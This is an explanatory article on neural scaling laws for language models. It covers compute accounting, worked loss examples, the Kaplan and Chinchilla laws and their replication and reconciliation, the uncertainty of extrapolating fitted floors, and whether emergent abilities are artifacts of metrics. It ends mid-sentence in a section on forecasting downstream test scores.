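# Scaling laws for training and test-time compute, and whether they predict continued growth in AI capability

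## What scaling laws measure and what forecasters ask of them

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a machine-learning model's performance to the resources put into it. Researchers obtain them by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used in training. In the original laws, performance means how well the model predicts text. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that prediction error falls predictably as each resource grows, following a straight line when both axes of the plot are logarithmic.

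AI developers use these laws to plan expensive training runs from cheap ones. Forecasters want to know whether AI systems will keep gaining ability as spending on computation rises, and whether they will become able to complete whole software projects without human rescue. The formulas alone cannot answer these questions, because what they measure is only indirectly related to finishing a piece of software.

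### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a long calculation containing billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The number of parameters is usually written N. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens in training. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

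The three quantities are related by the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives by counting operations. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would have changed the error. This takes about 4N operations, bringing the total to 6N per token. Chinchilla, the model introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

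The estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the input. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time. They warned that this computation starts to matter when the input is longer than about twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a width of 10,000, that is 120,000 tokens, and current models often process longer texts.

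### Loss, worked out on one sentence

During its main training, a model is trained only to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss scores those probabilities by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the ones given to the true next tokens. Suppose each word in "The kettle began to boil" is a token and a model, starting after "The", gives the true next words these probabilities: "kettle" 0.01, "began" 0.10, "to" 0.80, "boil" 0.50. The negative logarithms are 4.61, 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, 1.96, is the loss. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

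A better model might assign the words probabilities of 0.01, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.80, which gives a loss of 1.64. All of the improvement comes from the last three words. The loss on "kettle" is 4.61 for both models, since nobody who has read only "The" could know that "kettle" comes next. Any text has some loss of this kind, which no amount of training can remove. Researchers call it the irreducible loss, and the remainder the reducible loss.

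Loss is a meaningful measure only if the model has not seen the test text before. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, on news articles published about a year after the models' release. It reports loss in bits per byte of text, a unit that does not depend on how a model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. The loss was 0.80 bits per byte for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.66 for the one with 4 billion, and 0.60 for the one with 14 billion. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. Loss per token is harder to compare because different tokenizers lead to different scores, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

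Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding advances in AI, and publishes the loss of OpenAI's models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This drop in loss means that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

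### Where the compute goes

Modern models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and 6ND estimates the compute this stage uses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL uses about 2N operations for each token the model writes and up to a further 6N for each token it then learns from.

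Developers once used little compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, quotes an estimate that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. According to the same passage, RL compute grew more than tenfold between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3.

Once the model is trained and in use, generating each token takes about 2N operations, because there is no backward pass. An answer of 10,000 tokens from a model of Chinchilla's size would take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 420 million such answers would use as much compute as its training. Compute used at this stage is called test-time compute. Users can increase it by having the model reason for longer or try several times, or by splitting the work among several copies.

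### Three shapes of curve

Nearly all claims about scaling rest on one of three curves. The numbers below are invented to show the curves' shapes, and compute is given in multiples of a starting budget.

Pretraining loss follows a power law with a floor: L = E + A / C^α. E is the irreducible loss, A sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks. With E = 1.5, A = 1 and α = 0.155:

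| Compute | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Gain from the last tenfold | – | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible loss, here 30%. The absolute gains therefore get smaller, and halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times the compute.

A saturating S-curve suits measures with a ceiling, such as the pass rate, the share of tasks a model solves on a single try. One common form is R = R_max / (1 + (M/C)^B), where R_max is the ceiling or asymptote, M is the compute at which the model gets halfway there, and B sets the steepness. With a ceiling of 80%, M = 100 and B = 1:

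| Compute | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.8% | 7.3% | 40.0% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 6.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 6.5 |

A tenfold increase in the compute budget adds 33 points in the middle of the curve but only 6.5 at either end.

On a straight line against the logarithm of compute, S = a + b × log₁₀ C, every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. With a = 20 and b = 12:

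| Compute | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 68 |
| Extra compute for those 12 points | – | 9 | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |

This looks like steady progress on a chart, and in one sense it is, but Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* stresses that equal steps in quality require exponentially increasing compute. If the score is a percentage, the line must eventually bend, because extending it to ten million times the starting compute would give a score of 104%.

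### The first laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) ran the first broad test of such curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data, using roughly 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four fields, but much more slowly than theory predicted. Most theoretical work gave an exponent of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, ten times as much data removes 68% of the error. For models that predict words, they measured an exponent of about −0.066, at which ten times as much data removes 14%. Better model designs moved the whole curve down without making it steeper.

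They also divided the curve into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law, and eventually the error should settle at a floor, which they reached only in toy problems. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) then used the curves for an early kind of forecast, calculating how much data a target accuracy would require.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, added model size and compute. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When the other factors weren't limiting, loss was proportional to N^−0.076 for parameters (N), D^−0.095 for training tokens (D) and C^−0.050 for compute (C). The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, but its slope is shallow. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about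 a million times more compute. The network's proportions, such as the ratio of depth to width, hardly affected the loss.

The finding with the largest practical effect was that most new compute should go into model size, because large models learned more from each token than small ones did. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much data, with training stopped well before the model had learned all it could. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* corrected this two years later, recommending far more data.

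### From compute to useful work

A forecast that starts from spending and ends at software projects has four links.

1. Inputs grow. Companies have to build data centres, find or make training data and improve their methods, and the forecast needs a rate for each.
2. More compute lowers the loss. Scaling laws in the strict sense cover this link and no other. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the lead author of the 2020 paper, who is now chief science officer at Anthropic, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.
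3. Lower loss raises test scores. Kaplan and colleagues left this open in 2020, and the connection turns out to be loose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL, which pretraining loss does not register.
4. Higher test scores bring more useful work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites a report from Anthropic that its Mythos model raised the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, while staff put their own gain in productivity at around fourfold. METR warns that estimates of this kind need great caution and that output of code is hard to translate into research productivity.

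Forecasters can also skip the middle of the chain by plotting a measure close to real work against the date and extending the line. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This method avoids the errors of links two and three, but it doesn't explain why the line rises.

A trend in calendar time depends on how fast compute grows as well as on the scaling law. If the straight-line curve above holds exactly and compute grows fourfold a year, the score rises about 7 points a year. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, the score rises 3.6 points a year. A forecaster who saw only scores and dates would see the trend break, even though the law had not changed.

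OpenAI's loss figures show the difficulty in practice. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP. That chart would help, because dates don't show how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better methods.

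Better methods can account for much of the growth in capability over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Such gains in what researchers call algorithmic efficiency raise the trend even without more computing hardware. Several changes can also happen at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research group, found that capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models. Heavier RL, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning were all introduced within a few months of one another during that period.

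Even a true scaling law in compute is most reliable between the points that researchers measured. They can interpolate the loss of a mid-sized model from smaller and larger ones, but the choice of formula begins to matter when they extrapolate to a model a thousand times larger than any in the sample. For example, a power law with no floor, drawn through the first two losses in the table above (2.50 and 2.20), gives 1.94 at 100× instead of 1.99, a gap that noise could easily hide. At 10,000× it gives 1.50 instead of 1.74, and beyond that its predictions fall below the floor.

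S-curves are harder to extrapolate, because early measurements give very little information about the ceiling. An S-curve with a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint of 50× starts at 0.8% and 6.7%, almost the same as the curve above, which ends up twice as high. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method all vary between studies, and that each can change the conclusion.

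Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own extrapolation had to fail. Their recipe increases data so slowly as compute (C) grows that, by their data law, loss could fall no faster than C^−0.03 once data ran short. By their compute law, loss would fall as C^−0.05 indefinitely. The two lines cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and beyond that point at least one of the laws must be wrong. Chinchilla's training run used about two-thirds of that compute in 2022, though the crossing point had seemed many orders of magnitude away in 2020.

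## The Chinchilla law for training a model on a fixed compute budget

A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between a larger model and more text, because under C ≈ 6ND, adding parameters reduces the number of tokens the model can be trained on. After Kaplan and colleagues published their advice in 2020, most developers chose larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

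In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested that choice. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow at equal rates, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens.

### Three estimates of the best split

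Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponents a and b in N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens that give the lowest loss for compute C. Because C is proportional to N × D, the exponents add up to 1.

The training-curve method uses models with between 70 million and 10 billion parameters. DeepMind trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and smoothed the loss from each run into a continuous curve. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. They fitted a power law to these values to get the exponents.

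The IsoFLOP method fixes the compute instead. DeepMind chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving larger models fewer tokens. For each budget, the plot of final loss against model size is U-shaped, because small models lack capacity and large ones have seen too little text. DeepMind fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes.

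The formula fit uses the final losses from both sets of experiments to find one equation for loss in terms of N and D. The best split then follows from the equation by calculus.

| Method | a (model size) | b (data) | For 10× compute, model grows | For 10× compute, data grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Formula fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |
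| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |

The gap between the recommendations widens as compute grows. For a thousand times the compute, the 2020 exponents imply a model about 155 times larger and only 6.5 times the data, while equal scaling implies about 32 times of each. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on a second collection of web text and on GitHub code, and got model-size exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the kind of text.

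### The formula and its optimum

The equation behind the formula fit is what most people now mean by the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is how far above E the loss of a model with N parameters would remain even with unlimited training. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, read once. Increasing only the model size or only the amount of text cannot remove both terms, so an infinitely large model trained on D tokens would still have a loss of E + B/D^β.

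Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents α and β are both below the 0.5 that theory suggests, as were the exponents in Hestness and colleagues' experiments.

To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, which leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N gives a simple condition:

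α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

On the left is the model-size penalty multiplied by its exponent, and on the right the data penalty multiplied by its own. If the right-hand side is larger, the developer should move compute from parameters to tokens. Solving for N and D gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents are therefore a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, which is the equal-growth rule. Model size and data grow together because their penalties shrink at similar rates.

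The same algebra shows that both penalties are proportional to C^(−γ) along the optimal path, where γ = αβ/(α+β). With the published constants, γ is about 0.154. Ten times the compute, split optimally, therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, a reduction of only about 30%.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

The three methods agreed that Gopher was far too large for its budget and that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained one at the top of that range and called it Chinchilla. With the published constants, the formula gives these losses for the two models:

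| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's reducible loss comes from too little data. Making the model four times smaller costs 0.031, and reading almost five times as much text gains 0.088. (The budgets are only roughly equal. By the 6ND estimate Chinchilla used about 17% more compute, though DeepMind says the two models used the same number of FLOP.)

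Chinchilla did outperform Gopher. It predicted text more accurately on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, but Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and so is more likely to have seen some of the test text before. They put more weight on question answering. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter as much compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of large models and did no runs at intermediate scales.

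### What the replication corrected

The formula fit gave slightly different results from the other two methods, and its reported precision was odd. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce it. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They converted the chart to SVG, which stores each dot's coordinates and colour as text, then read model size and compute from the dot's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 training runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

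The published formula fitted these points badly, mostly because of rounding. The data exponent β was 0.2849, as a comment in the paper's source file shows, but the paper printed 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%.

A second error was that the fitting software stopped too early. The software adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvement becomes negligible. DeepMind's researchers had averaged the fit's errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

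The early stop also explains why the confidence intervals were too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455. They got this interval by refitting the formula to many random subsets of the data, but the software stopped early each time, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the results were almost identical. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs. With DeepMind's data, the interval should be about 50 times wider.

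Their corrected fit is:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With the corrected constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted advantage shrinks from 0.057 to 0.026, but its design looks closer to optimal. The published fit called for about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit says the best use of Chinchilla's compute is a model with 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what DeepMind built. The replication therefore resolved the contradiction, and all three methods now support a ratio of about 20.

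It also changed the forecast. The table extends both versions from Chinchilla's budget, assuming the best split each time.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model size (corrected fit) | 73 billion | 238 billion | 774 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Best number of tokens (corrected fit) | 1.3 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 12.7 trillion | 38.9 trillion |
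| Loss (corrected fit) | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| Loss (published fit) | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.77 |

The corrected γ is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% in the published fit. But the corrected floor is higher, so the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget is 0.16, compared with 0.24 in the published fit.

The best split is still very uncertain at today's scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

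### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment training makes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended with the learning rate still high. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this made small amounts of data look less useful than they were, but nobody had checked whether the schedule changed the best split.

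Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then made one correction at a time. The figures are for RefinedWeb, one of their two collections of web text; the other gave similar results.

| Set-up | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets tested |
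|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. The 0.73 that they recommended includes an adjustment for batch size.)

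The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute. It accounts for about 10% of the total compute in a large model but about 90% in the smallest ones, so their count greatly understated how much compute small models used.

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study it lasted for the first 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. That is more than the ideal total amount of training data for a small model, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to finish it. Because larger budgets didn't have this problem, the best amount of data seemed to grow very slowly with compute, and the best model size very fast.

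Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, although DeepMind had thought this change decisive. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 without any decay in the final step of their analysis. Decay lowers the loss but hardly affects how a developer should divide compute between model size and training data.

The final correction was mostly to batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. The 2020 study used about 524,000 tokens for every model, which gives a small model on a small budget only a few hundred adjustments. Once each model had suitable settings, the fitted law predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

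Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a partly similar explanation, mostly by simulation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into the numbers a model works with. That table is a negligible part of a large model, but at around 20 million parameters it makes up half of the total. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated 20 models in the 2020 study's size range, and left the embeddings out of the parameter counts. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. They then checked this by training five tiny models, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

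Pearce and Song attribute the gap mainly to the counting, combined with small models. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the counting explains less than half of the gap, and the long warm-up and untuned settings explain most of the rest. Porian and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point, because their runs used about a thousand times more compute and were close in scale to the original study. Both groups agree that the faults are largest in small models and shrink as models grow. Errors at the small end still change the slope of the fitted line, so they also distort extrapolations to larger scales.

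### How much error the 20-to-1 ratio survives

Some of Chinchilla's inputs were also unclear. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the published dimensions of the 50 models DeepMind listed to recalculate their parameter counts. With the standard formula, every count differed from the one DeepMind reported, by 7.4% on average and by 15.2% at most. A modified formula reproduced 44 of the 50 reported counts, but it isn't clear why DeepMind would have used it.

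This made almost no difference. With any of the three sets of counts, the fitted constants stayed within their error bars and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The standard formula even made the ratio vary slightly less with compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately altered the parameter counts to see what kinds of error would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio of data to parameters but not its trend, so model size and data still grow together. Random errors mainly widen the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorts the result more, because it changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large model's. When they shifted the counts by up to 40 million parameters in either direction, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall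 with compute. Leaving out the embeddings, as in 2020, is roughly an error of this kind.

Many developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, use the IsoFLOP method, but it has a flaw too. It fits a parabola to each valley in the loss, and the valleys are only approximately parabolic. If α and β differ, one side of the valley is steeper than the other, so the bottom of the fitted parabola lands slightly to one side of the true optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens even with noise-free data. The error is small for the Chinchilla formula (4% for a wide range of model sizes), but real experiments add other errors, such as those from sampling a valley off-centre. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the IsoFLOP method recommended about 60% more tokens than fitting the formula did.

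Czech and colleagues estimate that following this advice would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, in a training run the size of Llama 3's largest. The waste is small for a 60% error because the valleys slope gently near the bottom, so a developer can miss the best ratio by a fair margin and waste little compute.

The split has also held up better than the formula it came from. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalysed the recovered Chinchilla data and found that general-purpose methods such as neural-network regression fitted the 245 points better than the five-constant formula did. But the best splits derived from the neural network were close to the formula's.

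### What the law claims, and what its floor means

The Chinchilla law is meant to minimise pretraining loss for a given training budget, under the training recipe and range of scales used to fit it. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. To reduce that compute, developers often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The law also assumes an unlimited supply of new text, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to training runs that used each text less than once on average. It covers only loss, which Porian and colleagues call a broader limitation of the whole approach because most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models as small as theirs.

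Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at their highest compute budgets than a power law predicts, so their rule may still overestimate how large the biggest models should be.

For forecasting, the main change from 2020 is the floor, which Kaplan and colleagues' pure power law for compute lacked. A forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, gives a formula for each curve, rescaled so that the two can share one chart. They yield these losses:

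| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 3.32 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Law with a floor of 1.69 | 3.55 | 2.61 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.74 |

Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP the curves differ by no more than 0.05, so a researcher with data only from that range could easily pick the wrong one. At 10²⁶ they differ by almost 0.5. The pure power law drops below the other curve's floor at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, close to where Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own laws would contradict each other.

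The floor also explains why the two studies reported such different exponents for compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was between 0.050 and 0.057, depending on the adjustment for batch size. Chinchilla's is 0.155 to 0.178, but it describes only the reducible part of the loss, so the larger value does not mean that extra compute lowers the loss more. When Pearce and Song simulated data from the Chinchilla formula and fitted it as Kaplan and colleagues had, with no floor, no embedding parameters and only small models, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

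Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal reader. If that were right, the fit would have measured a property of language, and a forecaster would know how much improvement is left. The evidence for this interpretation is weak. No model has reached a loss close to E, so its value is extrapolated entirely from higher losses. The replication changed the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82 using part of the same data, and to 1.89 when it included the five outliers.

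The value of E also depends on the equation. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, and a rival called Farseer gave one close to zero. The paper argues for the lower value because a long enough context often leaves only one possible continuation, so the average unpredictability should keep falling as models take in more text at once. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, notes that if researchers fit a separate floor for each model design, the floors can account for differences within the measured range without identifying any real limit. E is best read as the constant that makes the Chinchilla formula fit, for one kind of text and one way of splitting it into tokens.

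How much this matters depends on how far the forecast extrapolates and what quantity it predicts. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits disagreed about the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of that spread arises because the fitting software stops before it finds the best fit. But on synthetic data, the paper found two fits within 1% of the best possible one that still disagreed by a factor of 75.

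Yet at least one forecast over that distance has succeeded. Marin, an open research community, reports on the web page for its model *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* that it registered a prediction of the final loss before a training run of 10²³ FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. It based the prediction on runs with at most 1/300 of that compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the predicted value.

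The two results are compatible because the curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, at Chinchilla's budget, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about 15% of the compute, and a 3% error corresponds to a factor of 14. A careful fit should therefore predict the next model's loss well, but an estimate of the compute needed to reach a much lower loss may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even if the curve passes through every point.

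## Whether lower prediction loss means greater ability

Marin forecast the loss of a large model to within 0.2%, but that forecast did not cover the model's abilities. Loss is an average over every token of a text, including the many that any competent model predicts easily. Tests measure something narrower, such as whether the model picks the right option in an exam question or writes a program that runs. Predicting a test score requires a second curve that relates loss to scores, and forecasts that rely on it fail much more often than forecasts of loss.

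### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large models did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the small models' results would not have predicted it. On an arithmetic test with problems such as adding two three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On the MMLU exam, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly did. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model beat chance until Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

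Loss fell smoothly throughout the range where scores stayed at zero, so forecasters could not use it to tell where scores would jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other requires the model to rank the correct option first.

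The arithmetic behind the first metric is simple. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, all ten are equally hard, and the model has a loss of L on each. The chance of producing one token correctly is e^(−L), so the chance of producing all ten is e^(−10L). In this invented example, every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss:

| Compute | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
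| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of one correct token | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of all ten correct | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% |

A researcher who saw only the first two columns of the bottom row would conclude that the model can't do the task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, and the improvement became smooth. They also found, using a larger set of test questions, that the small models' exact-match scores were slightly above zero. They even produced "emergence" in image-recognition models, which weren't known for emergent abilities, by choosing a strict enough metric.

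The word "mirage" is a little too strong, though. A program with one wrong token often doesn't run, so exact match may be the measure that matters to the user. The argument is still useful for forecasting, because one can predict the smooth quantity and then convert it into the score.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict from loss, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.40 but one of the wrong ones 0.45, and answers incorrectly, although its loss on the correct option has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale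 Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the effect of the wrong options as a major reason why such scores are hard to forecast.

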